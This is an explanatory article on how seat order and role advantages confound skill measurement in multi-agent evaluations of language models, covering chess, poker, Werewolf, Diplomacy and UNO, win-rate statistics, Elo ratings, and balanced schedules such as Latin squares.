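# Separating agent skill from positional advantage in multi-agent evaluations

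## What a game result mixes together

A multi-agent evaluation tests AI systems by having them play, bargain or argue against one another and recording how each one does. Researchers have tested programs on games since the early days of computing, and they now commonly test large language models this way too, partly because a fixed exam stops separating models once the best ones answer nearly every question, while opponents improve along with the field. An agent is the model being tested together with the software through which it acts. Each agent occupies a seat, which is a place in the order of play, such as White in chess or the dealer in poker. In some games it also has a role with its own powers, information or goal.

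*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes a platform on which language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf. Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance. In two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em, the form of poker that researchers study most, each player holds two private cards and bets as shared cards are dealt face up. Players count their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Werewolf is an eight-player game of discussion and voting. Two players are secretly Werewolves, who try to kill one player each night, and the other six are villagers, who win by voting both Werewolves out. One villager, the Seer, learns a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player from the Werewolves.

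### The parts of a result

An agent's result in a single game is roughly a sum:

result = skill difference + positional advantage + environmental luck + effect of other agents + remaining noise

Evaluators usually want to measure the part of a game result that comes from a difference in skill. In chess, the more skilled agent tends to find better moves. In poker, it tends to make more money from the same cards, and in Werewolf, it is better at spotting a liar or passing for an honest villager.

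Positional advantage is the change in expected result that comes from the seat or role, with the agents held the same. White scores about 55% in ordinary chess, counting a draw as half a win. The advantage is larger in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), the program Obscuro played itself 10,000 times and White scored 57.5%. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a near-perfect strategy for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and used it to prove that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In Werewolf, the advantage depends on the details of the rules. With copies of one model in all eight seats, the village won 73.4% of games under standard rules and 56.7% under the rules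 that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues finally adopted.

Environmental luck covers chance events outside the agents' control, such as the deal in a card game. Chess has no luck of this kind unless the organiser adds some, for example by drawing the opening position at random. In Werewolf, the random assignment of roles is environmental luck, but the advantage a role gives its player is positional.

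The next part, the effect of other agents, depends on who fills the other seats and how their habits interact with the agent's own. A Werewolf with a clumsy partner can play well and still lose. In the Game Arena chess matches, the number of retries a model needed after illegal or garbled moves varied considerably with the strength of its opponent. In the poker results, GPT-5 mini finished last of ten models by a wide margin, losing about 95 big blinds per 100 hands, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places above it.

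The remaining noise comes from the agents themselves. A language model samples its output, so it may play different moves in the same chess position, bluff with a poker hand once and fold it the next time, or word a Werewolf accusation more or less persuasively. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of test questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. When two models were compared on the same questions, prediction noise was larger than data noise on most of the question-and-answer tests Wang examined. In a card game, the deals correspond to the questions, so replaying one deal many times would average out the agents' noise but not the luck of that deal.

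The sum is a simplification, since the parts can interact. Among human chess players, for instance, White's advantage tends to grow with the players' strength, so a single value for that advantage will not fit every pair.

### Bias and variance

If one agent gets the better seat more often, its results are biased upward by the same amount on average, however long the match lasts. The cards favour each side equally in the long run, but the variance they add can hide a real difference in skill over any match of practical length.

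Suppose two equally good players meet at limit hold'em and a scheduling error gives one of them the dealer's seat in 60% of hands. That player wins an average of about 89 thousandths of a big blind per hand in that seat and loses the same amount per hand in the other 40%, for a net profit of about 18 thousandths per hand. Cepheus, the near-perfect program of Bowling and colleagues, beat a strong 2011 competition program by only 8 thousandths per hand. The scheduling error would therefore look like a skill gap more than twice as large as the one between those two programs, and playing more hands on the same schedule would not reduce it.

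Giving both players the dealer's seat equally often removes the bias, but the result of a single hand still has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 thousandths of a big blind. After 100,000 hands, the average is still uncertain by 31 thousandths either way. Narrowing that to 8 thousandths, the size of Cepheus's lead over the 2011 program, takes about 1.5 million hands. Replaying each deal with the seats exchanged addresses both the bias and the variance.

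A confound is any factor other than skill that differs between the agents being compared and affects the result, so its effect looks like skill. For example, one agent may get good seats more often or face weaker opponents.

### How much a win rate can tell

The simplest summary of a match is the win rate, the share of games won. Where draws are possible, evaluators usually use the expected score, which counts each draw as half a win. The choice of measure matters. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a chess engine play itself at three strength settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, White's win rate fell from 51.0% to 42.4%, but draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%, so White's expected score fell by only about one percentage point.

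The standard error states how far an observed win rate typically lies from the rate that endless play would give. For a true win rate *p* and *n* independent games without draws it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 30 games and an even score, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points, so the interval extends about 18 points either way. A 15–15 result is therefore compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 32% to 68%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving the interval takes four times as many games. An interval of 5 points either way takes about 385 games, and one of a single point either way takes about 9,600.

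Comparing two agents through their results against a third is harder still, because both win rates carry error. The interval for the difference is wider by a factor of √2, so 30 games each leaves an uncertainty of about 25 percentage points either way. Picking the best from a long list is even harder. Flick and colleagues compared ten chess openings with 290 games apiece, and simulated many such studies in which the openings' true win rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. The opening that came first was truly the best in only about 44% of the simulations. Bowling and colleagues faced the same problem when visitors to a website played short matches against Cepheus, and they warn that the highest scorers were more likely the luckiest players than the strongest. They therefore ranked the visitors on half of each one's games and measured them on the other half.

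The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which they often aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, recommends a wider, "clustered" standard error when test items come in related groups. Poker hands in Game Arena come in episodes of 100, and each model can base its decisions on its opponent's earlier play in the same episode. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore treated each episode as a single unit when they computed their intervals.

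A confidence interval of this kind measures variance only. If the seats are unequal, it closes in on the wrong number.

### From wins to ratings

With more than two agents, evaluators usually turn the results into a rating. Most start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a positive strength γᵢ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An agent twice as strong as its opponent wins two games in three. Put another way, the logarithm of the odds that *i* beats *j* equals the difference between the logarithms of their strengths. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is a restatement in handier units. With R = 400 log₁₀ γ, the expected score becomes

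$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Under Elo, a player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91%, or odds of 10 to 1, with a 400-point lead. Only rating differences affect these predictions, so the zero point must be chosen. Game Arena's chess table sets its weakest model's rating to zero.

Fitting the model means finding ratings that make each agent's predicted total score equal its actual total. An agent that won every game would need an infinite rating. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (2026), which rates game-playing programs against a fixed set of opponents, avoids this by adding one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating.

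Neither formula has a term for the seat, so any effect of the seats on the scores ends up in the ratings unless the evaluator balances the seats or adds a side term to the model.

Take two agents of exactly equal skill at a game in which the first mover wins 60% of the time and nobody draws. Agent A moves first in 80% of the games. Its win rate is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

A 56% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.56/0.44), or about 42 points, although the true gap is zero. After 30 games, the interval around 56% runs from about 38% to 74%, so few people would conclude that A is stronger. After 10,000 games, it runs from 55% to 57%, and A would seem to be clearly stronger even though it isn't.

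These numbers are plausible. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones. An error of 42 points is also large enough to change a ranking. In the paper's combined ranking of 39 language models over ten games, the eleven models in places 14 to 24 are within 34 points of one another, so mistakenly adding 42 points to the lowest of them would move it above the other ten. The paper's scheduler guards against this by treating the two seat orders of each pair as separate matchups, each with its own quota of games.

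### Which skill

Even with balanced seats and a long match, evaluators have to choose what to measure. They can estimate an agent's skill in one role, its skill averaged over roles, or its performance against a given pool of opponents. These measures can rank the same agents differently.

Which of two players has the higher average win rate can depend on how much each role counts. For example, if Werewolf player A wins 50% of its games as a Werewolf and 60% on the village side, while player B wins 40% and 66%, then A is better as a Werewolf and B is better on the village side. If the two sides count equally, A leads by 55% to 53%. If they count as often as a random deal produces them, B leads by 59.5% to 57.5%, because in an eight-player game a player is a Werewolf in one game out of four. Both weightings are valid. Equal weights suit someone who cares equally about deceiving and detecting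 deception, while random-deal weights suit someone who wants to predict results at a randomly dealt table.

The choice of opponents matters at least as much. In the Game Arena poker tournament, Grok 4 came third, with an average profit of 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its average was high because it made large profits against a few opponents, above all GPT-5 mini. It would have looked weaker if judged by the number of opponents it beat. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated or similar entrants also distort the ratings of agents that counter or complement them. Entering a second copy of GPT-5 mini would probably have raised Grok 4's average without any change in how Grok 4 plays.

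Bowling and colleagues found that the ranking of two older versions of Hyperborean, a poker program from the University of Alberta, depended on the opponent. Against Cepheus, the 2009 version lost 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the 2007 version lost 27. Against an opponent built to exploit its weaknesses as fully as possible, the 2009 version would lose 441 and the 2007 version 298. Someone choosing a program to face unknown and possibly hostile opponents would therefore want the 2007 version.

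An evaluator must also decide whether the result should apply only to the opponents and deals used or also to others like them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes this distinction for question-and-answer tests, separating accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population they represent. Accuracy across the population is more uncertain, and two models can differ reliably on the fixed set without differing reliably on the population. The same distinction matters in games when agents have practised against the opponents later used to rate them. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top*, matches against the full pool both guided and measured the agents' improvement, so their ratings don't estimate how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

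## How large seat and role advantages are

Researchers have measured positional advantage by solving some games outright, running simple scripted programs against each other, putting copies of one model in every seat, and counting results in tournament records. The advantages they found range from none to a certain win, and most depend on the players as much as on the rules.

### Solved games

Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that in a two-player game like chess, with no chance and no hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Solving a game means finding out which of these holds. Victor Allis solved Connect Four in 1988, showing that the first player can always win on the standard board of seven columns and six rows. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw. That proof took almost two decades of calculation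 on multiple computers, according to *Fairer Chess* (Brams and Ismail, 2021).

Between perfect players, the first mover always wins Connect Four but has no advantage in checkers. Plomecka and colleagues list both results in a table of their ten games, calling the first-mover advantage "decisive" in Connect Four and entering "none" for checkers. Neither entry predicts what happens between language models. A first player who overlooks the winning line in Connect Four may lose, and two fallible checkers players may well do better from one side than the other. An evaluator would still have to balance the seats in checkers, or check that the models being tested score equally from both.

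Few games are small enough to solve. Researchers have solved Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group, on boards up to 6×6, but not on the standard 8×8 board. Chess is far too large to solve. For games that involve chance, a solution gives an average result instead of a definite win, loss or draw. In limit hold'em, for example, it gives the average value of the dealer's seat.

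### Scripted players

When nobody can solve a game, the easiest way to measure seat advantage is to have simple programs play it many times. Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025), in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, did this for UNO, a card game in which players race to empty their hands and can make opponents skip a turn or draw extra cards. They used two programs from a standard research toolkit, one that picks a legal card at random and one that follows fixed rules. Each program played 10,000 two-player games and 10,000 three-player games against copies of itself, and the opening player won most often.

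Moving first gives a small advantage. With two players, Romano Martinez and Roberts report a win rate of 48.96% for the second player, which leaves about 51% for the first. With 10,000 games, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the 95% interval for the second player's win rate runs from 48.0% to 49.9% and barely excludes 50%.

Even so, it affected the conclusions about language models. Each model played second against the random program, and the test was whether it won more than 48.96% of its games. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, won 50.03%, which is no better than random play against a baseline of 50% but a little better against the seat-adjusted one. However, the test treats the baseline as exactly known, when it is an estimate from 10,000 games. Allowing for error in both numbers, the gap of 1.07 points has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, so the evidence that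 this model beats random play is weak. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did best, winning 52.10%, and its lead over the baseline is larger than the wider margin of error.

Romano Martinez and Roberts also ran three-player games with the rule-based program in the first two seats and the random one in the third. The win rates were 36.38%, 35.00% and 28.62%. The third figure reflects both the seat and the weaker program. The gap of 1.4 points between the first two is a cleaner comparison because the same program sat in both seats. It still isn't purely the value of going first, because in the normal direction of play the opener moves just after the random player, while the second player moves just before it.

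Scripted programs never change, take almost no compute to run and are equally skilled by construction. But a random player cannot exploit the opening move, so a seat worth one point to it could be worth more or less to an agent that plans ahead.

### One model in every seat

Self-play fills every seat with copies of one agent, which keeps skill equal while using the kind of agent under evaluation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it to balance the rules of Werewolf, after the standard rules heavily favoured the village in pilot games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets.

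| Rules | What changed | Village win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A random player speaks and votes first; a tied vote eliminates a player at random; the Doctor may protect anyone, every night | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | The Doctor may no longer protect themselves | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Peaceful ties, fixed order | A tied vote, by day or night, eliminates nobody; the order of speaking and voting is fixed | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
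| Adopted rules | The Doctor may not protect the same player two nights running; the first speaker and first voter rotate | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues trace the first figure to a simple strategy. The Seer normally has to hide to avoid being killed by the Werewolves, but under the standard rules the Seer can announce the role at once and the Doctor can protect that player every night. The Werewolves then cannot kill the Seer while the Doctor lives, and the Seer reports a new finding each morning. Neither side needs much persuasion or deception, the skills the game is meant to test.

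Together, the rule changes cut the village side's advantage over the Werewolves from 47 percentage points to 13. Under the standard rules, a player on the village side won 73.4% of the time and a Werewolf 26.6%. Under the adopted rules, the village win rate was 16.7 points lower, with a margin of error of about 6, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

It is much less clear which rule change caused the change in the village's win rate. The ban on self-protection lowered it by one point, well within the noise, which is unsurprising because a Doctor who guards the Seer every night never self-protects. The ban on consecutive protection restricts the Seer–Doctor strategy most directly, but it came in the last step, where the drop of 3.9 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 6. Nearly all the measurable change came with the third set of rules, which changed both the treatment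 of ties and the order of speaking and voting. Peaceful ties are a plausible cause, because Werewolves who manage to split the day's vote can now save themselves, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the fixed order because it did not test each change alone.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose self-play because nobody can compute perfect play for a game conducted in ordinary language, and they acknowledge that the win rates would change if a different model played. A model that lies better than it detects lies would give the Werewolves more wins under the same rules. The 56.7% figure measures the rules as Gemini 3 Pro Preview plays them. It is better evidence that the new rules are more even than the old ones than of the exact balance for, say, a table of eight different models.

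### Tournament records

Records of ordinary matches cover many different agents, but the agents are not equally skilled. If stronger agents happened to move first more often, their skill would look like a seat advantage. The records are most useful when the organisers had every pair of agents play in both seat orders.

Plomecka and colleagues cite a 61.6% win rate for the first mover in Dark Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The rate is based on 2,424 games. If the games were independent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the advantage is real for this pool of models. A 61.6% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 82 Elo points. Nobody has solved the game, even on a four-by-four board, so there is no figure for perfect play to compare it with.

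Chess has the longest records. Brams and Ismail collect figures for people and programs, mostly as White's share of decisive (not drawn) games. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Players | Games drawn | White's share of decisive games | White's expected score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rated 2100 or above | 35% | 55% | 53.3% | 23 |
| People rated 2700 or above | 58% | 64% | 55.9% | 41 |
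| AlphaZero against itself | 98% | 86% | 50.7% | 5 |
| Two TCEC superfinals | 75.5% | 100% | 62.3% | 87 |

AlphaZero, the chess program that Google DeepMind trained through self-play, played 10,000 games against itself at a minute per move. In two successive finals of TCEC, an unofficial world championship for chess programs, White won all 49 decisive games.

Brams and Ismail conclude that strong programs "substantially amplify" White's advantage, and White's share of decisive games rises from 55% to 86% with AlphaZero. But AlphaZero drew nearly all its games, so White's expected score against an equal opponent was under 51%, lower than among people. An evaluator who counts draws as half a win would barely need to correct AlphaZero's results for colour, while one who counts only wins would find White winning six times as often as Black. Among people, White's expected score and share of decisive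 games both rise with playing strength, and some rating models include this pattern.

The organisers selected 50 openings for each TCEC final, and each program played every opening once from each side. White's 62% describes games from those openings and is little evidence of how often White would win from the normal starting position.

Giving each player an equal number of games with each colour may not remove all positional advantage. In chess matches between players rated above 2500 from 1970 to 2010, the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that the player who had White in the first game won 57% of the time, although both players had White equally often. Among players rated above 2600, the figure was 62%. Agents that remember earlier games, as the models do within an episode of Game Arena poker, might show a similar effect, but agents that start every game afresh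 should not.

Brams and Ismail propose reducing White's edge by changing the order of moves. After White's first move, Black would move twice, then White twice, and then the players would alternate as usual. The engine Stockfish values White's advantage at a fifth of a pawn in two classical openings, and at between zero and a tenth of a pawn in the main lines that Brams and Ismail tried under the new order. They analyzed only a few positions with one engine and played no games, so the effect on results is unknown.

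Researchers can also measure role advantages from tournament records. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at NeurIPS 2025, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf with two mafia, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The organisers compared each agent's win rate in each role with its average over all roles. Agents consistently did better than their own average as mafia and tended to do worse in the other three roles. In Codenames, a word-guessing game between two teams, the differences centred on zero.

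The mafia's advantage comes partly from errors. In the final stage, 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid action. Many of these invalid actions were night actions by the doctor or the detective, which the software silently corrected, so the village side may have wasted some of its special powers. Players were also eliminated if they cast two invalid votes in a row. The mafia win as soon as they equal the other players in number, so losing two of the other four players to invalid votes could let the mafia win. The roles might be more even for agents that reliably followed the rules.

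Gemini 3 Pro Preview's games of Werewolf favoured the village, while the competition's games of Secret Mafia favoured the mafia. The number of players may explain the reversal, because two hidden enemies are harder to beat among six players, as in Secret Mafia, than among eight, as in Werewolf. But the agents also differed, and many of the competition's entrants were small models with fewer than nine billion parameters. Either difference would be enough to explain the reversal, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

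### Advantages that differ between models

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* that models differ in how much they gain from the same seat under the same rules. They tested twelve language models against three fixed opponents at tower defence, a card battle and turn-based combat. In each round, the models submit a plan, such as which units to buy and where to place them, and a simulator plays it out. Each model played in both move orders.

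For most models, the win rate when moving first was within five percentage points of the win rate when moving second. Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, while Qwen-Max's was 16.7 points lower and ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower.

Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, but the number of rounds allows an estimate. The 4,320 rounds come to 360 per model, or about 180 in each position. If the rounds were independent, the difference between a model's win rates in the two positions would have a standard error of about 5 points. Most of the small effects are therefore no larger than noise would produce if the seat made no difference. Gemini 2 Flash's 13.2 points is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. With twelve models, at least one would show a difference that large by luck roughly one time in ten. The figures for Qwen-Max and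 ChatGPT-4o are more than three and four standard errors from zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation for them.

The rounds were probably not independent, though. They appear to come in runs of five against the same opponent, and each model could revise its plan between rounds. In the worst case, the same side wins all five rounds of every run, and 180 rounds carry no more information than 36. The standard error is then nearly 12 points, and even ChatGPT-4o's result is less than two standard errors from zero. The true standard error lies somewhere between this and the figure for independent rounds. ChatGPT-4o probably did play better when moving second, Qwen-Max may have, and the result for Gemini 2 Flash could easily be luck.

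The order of play may affect ChatGPT-4o's results by changing how often it revises its plans. After a setback, it was 14.8 points more likely to revise its plan when it had moved first, and models that revised often tended to win less. The link between revising and winning less is based on only twelve models and could be chance.

Taken at face value, the difference between ChatGPT-4o's win rates when moving first and second is large enough to change its rank. It won 58.6% of its rounds overall and placed fifth of the twelve models. It would have won about 48% and placed seventh if it had always moved first, or about 69% and placed third if it had always moved second. Correcting its score by the average first-mover effect of all twelve models would not have helped much, since most of the others showed little effect in either direction.

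A role's value can also change as an agent improves. One team in the MindGames competition reported raising its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The agent's advantage from playing mafia instead of villager fell from more than 70 percentage points to around 30, under the same rules. An advantage measured with this year's models may therefore not hold for next year's.

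Measuring the seat effect separately for each model takes many games. About 385 games are enough to estimate a model's overall win rate to within 5 percentage points, but estimating the difference between its win rates in two seats with the same precision takes about 770 games in each seat, or 1,540 in total. Having every model play both seats equally often takes fewer games because it balances the seat effect without measuring it.

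## Fixing, randomising and rotating seats

An evaluator facing unequal seats can give the tested agent the same seat in every game, draw its seat at random, or rotate it through all the seats on a schedule. Researchers have used fixed and random seats in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players compete for 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins. In "full-press" Diplomacy, players exchange messages and then write secret orders, which all take effect at once. The "no-press" version omits the messages.

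In Diplomacy, a player's seat is its country, and the countries are unequal from the start. Russia begins with four supply centres and the others with three. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai et al., 2025) scores a game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all seven squares, which gives Russia 22.9% in the opening position and each other country 12.9%. The countries also differ in geography, as Turkey has a corner of the map while Austria has rivals on nearly every side.

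### The same country every time

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) always gave the tested model France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, played the other countries. Each tested model played 20 full-press games that ended no later than game year 1925, and its score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. Scores ran from 29.4 ± 1.0 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 ± 3.1 for OpenAI's o3. Every model had the same country and opponents, so neither can explain that gap. However, the top six models scored within 3.1 points of one another, with margins of ±2.5 to ±3.7 points, so their order is uncertain.

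Duffy and colleagues fixed the country to reduce variance. Suppose an agent's results with any one country have variance σ², and its average results with the different countries have variance τ². Over *n* games, the variance of its mean score is

$$\text{fixed: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}$$

Drawing the country at random might have widened o3's interval only modestly. If the reported ± 3.1 is a 95% interval, o3's scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points from game to game. If its average scores with the seven countries had a standard deviation of 4 points, which is a guess, a random draw would have widened the interval to about ± 3.5 points.

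Fixing the seat reduces variance, but the scores then measure only skill at playing France. Duffy and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for tests with all seven countries. The same limitation applies to their work on prompts. More aggressive instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10, which is unlikely to be luck. But France starts near unclaimed supply centres in Spain and Portugal, so the same instructions might help Austria less, or even hurt it.

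Fixing an agent's seat also means that an equal share of the score no longer reliably indicates equal skill. Xu and colleagues tested their program, DipLLM, at no-press Diplomacy by playing one agent against six copies of another, with one seventh, or 14.3%, as the baseline for equal skill. Seven identical agents average one seventh across all seven countries, but not necessarily with each country. The baseline is therefore valid only if the lone agent plays every country equally often, and Xu and colleagues do not state how they chose its country. This matters when margins are small. DipLLM scored 16.7% against Cicero, the Meta program that reached human-level play in 2022. That is 2.4 points above the baseline, while the opening positions alone differ by 10 points. An evaluator who always uses France needs a different baseline, such as the opponent model's own score as France.

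*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also fixed the tested model's countries, but the choice of countries depended on the number of agents in the game.

| Agents in the game | Countries of the tested model |
|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey |
| 4 | Russia |
| 5 | Germany |

Yao and colleagues describe this as a balanced evaluation. It allows fair comparisons between models tested in games of the same size, since each had the same countries, but not between games of different sizes. They report that models gave fewer successful orders and gained fewer supply centres as the number of agents grew, and conclude that models struggle with more complex interaction. But the tested model also went from three countries to one, and then from Russia to a country with a smaller starting force, so its gains in supply centres would probably have fallen even if the extra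 agents had made no difference.

### A random draw

In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe a Diplomacy agent built on a language model. They drew its country at random for each game and typically averaged results over 1,000 games. A random draw removes bias because an agent's skill cannot influence which country it gets, but any single game can still be lopsided.

When two seats are randomly assigned in each of 20 games, an agent gets each seat exactly ten times in only 18% of matches. The split is 12–8 or more uneven in about half of matches, and 14–6 or more uneven in about one in nine. In a game where the first mover wins 60% of the time, moving first in 14 of 20 games raises an agent's expected win rate against an equal opponent by 4 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 11 points for a 20-game win rate. In Connect Four between perfect players, though,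 the first mover always wins, so the same split would produce a 14–6 score between equal agents.

Seven seats are harder to balance by chance. In 20 games, an agent plays each country 2.9 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. There is a 30% chance that it misses at least one country entirely. In more than a third of matches, some country comes up six times or more, which is over twice its fair share. When two agents have separate draws, one may play Russia five times and the other not at all. With the guessed spread of 4 points between countries, this luck would add a standard error of about 1.3 points to the difference between two agents' average scores. By comparison, only 0.6 points separated o3 from second-placed Kimi K2 in the tests with France.

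The ordinary standard error already accounts for this luck if the evaluator draws the seat independently for each game, because seat changes add to the spread of the results. A random draw therefore gives a valid interval, though a wider one than necessary. The proportional imbalance also shrinks as the match gets longer. Over 1,000 games, an agent plays each country 143 times on average, with a standard deviation of 11.

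Guan and colleagues also played Richelieu against Cicero by randomly giving three countries to copies of one program and four to copies of the other. With four countries, each copy of Richelieu won 6.8% of games and each copy of Cicero 6.0%. With three, the figures were 6.7% and 6.1%. If both line-ups played the usual 1,000 games, Richelieu's average lead of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 0.4, so luck could explain it. More games would have reduced this error, but balancing the countries would hardly have helped, because even if some countries won 3% of games and others 10%, the differences between countries would account for only about 1% of the variance in who wins.

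### Rotation and Latin squares

Rotation puts the agent in every seat equally often, so the differences between seats cancel out of its average. The variance of that average is σ²/*n*, the same as with a fixed seat if results are about equally variable in every seat.

| Assignment | What the average score estimates | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Skill in one seat | σ²/*n* |
| Random | Skill averaged over seats, in proportion to the chance of drawing each | (σ² + τ²)/*n* |
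| Rotated | Skill averaged over seats, with equal weights | σ²/*n* |

This weakens the case for always using France. Duffy and colleagues could have had each model play three games as each country. With 21 games instead of 20, the average would have been about as precise and would have covered all seven countries. Drawing countries at random for 21 games would produce this even split only about once in 3,000 tries. A fixed seat is still better for studying one country closely, since three games reveal very little about how a model plays Austria. An evaluator who rotates seats should compute the margin of error from the variation within each country, because the ordinary formula treats differences between countries as noise and makes the margin too wide.

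The number of possible seatings grows quickly with the number of different agents. Two agents can sit in 2 orders, four in 24, seven in 5,040 and eight in 40,320. Duffy and colleagues spent up to $250 on 20 games, or up to $12.50 a game. At $12.50 a game, playing every order of seven different agents once would cost $63,000. There are far fewer seatings when some agents are identical. For example, one tested model playing against six copies of another has only seven distinct seatings.

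When all the agents differ, a Latin square gives the same balance of seats with far fewer games. It is a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. If the rows are games and the columns are seats, four agents need four games:

| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Game 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Game 3 | C | D | A | B |
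| Game 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each agent occupies each seat once. Eight agents need eight games in place of 40,320, and Diplomacy needs seven in place of 5,040.

The square does not balance who sits next to whom. In the grid above, B always plays immediately after A. In UNO, A would aim nearly all its skips and extra cards at B, and B would do badly if A happened to be the strongest attacker. Another Latin square largely fixes this:

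| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Game 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Game 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Game 4 | D | A | C | B |

Within the rows, read from left to right, every agent now comes directly after every other agent exactly once. The balance is still imperfect if play returns from the last seat to the first, because four games then contain 16 successions from one player to the next, which cannot be divided evenly among the 12 ordered pairs of agents. A practical remedy is to repeat the square several times, randomly reassigning the agents to the letters before each repetition. This keeps seats exactly balanced and balances neighbours on average.

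Similar designs exist for matches between two programs that each control several seats. In a match like Richelieu against Cicero, there are 35 ways to choose the three countries that go to one side, but seven are enough. With the countries numbered 1 to 7, they are 1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2 and 7-1-3. Each country appears in three of these groups. Each pair of countries appears in exactly one, which matters because a program that controls two neighbouring countries may find it easier to coordinate them. After one game with each group and another with the programs swapped, each program has played every country seven times.

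None of these designs balances the luck of the deal. Doing so requires replaying the same deal or random seed with the seats exchanged. If missing games leave the seats uneven, a rating model with a side term can correct for some of the imbalance.

### Balanced schedules in use

Balancing two seats takes almost no extra effort. In the Game Arena chess tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 40 games, 20 with each colour. Balancing colours within each pair is better than only balancing each model's overall total, because a model could otherwise have White against its closest rivals and Black against opponents it would beat anyway. Colour has little effect in chess, however. If White scores 55%, a random draw that gave one model White in 23 of 40 games would raise its expected score by less than a percentage point. Yao and colleagues also had models switch sides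 halfway through each pairing at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and switching matters much more in Connect Four than in chess.

Balancing roles as well as seats takes more planning. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, tested ten language models on 22 social games, including Werewolf and The Resistance, in which hidden Spies try to sabotage a team's missions. Every model played every role, and no model played against itself. The schedule depended on the type of game:

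- In two-player games, each pair of models met equally often.
- In games between two teams, one model filled every seat on a team. Each pair met six times, three times with each model on each side.
- In games where everyone plays for themselves, every seat went to a different model, and each pair of models shared roughly the same number of tables.

He and colleagues rotated the roles but randomised the seat order. A model typically played 54 episodes of a game, so in a four-player game it would take each seat 13.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. This is a reasonable compromise if the role matters more than the seat. They also replayed any episode in which a request to a model failed, so that technical faults did not affect the balance.

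When one model fills a whole team, a weak teammate from another company cannot lower its score. However, the result then measures how the model works with copies of itself, which may differ from how it works with other models.

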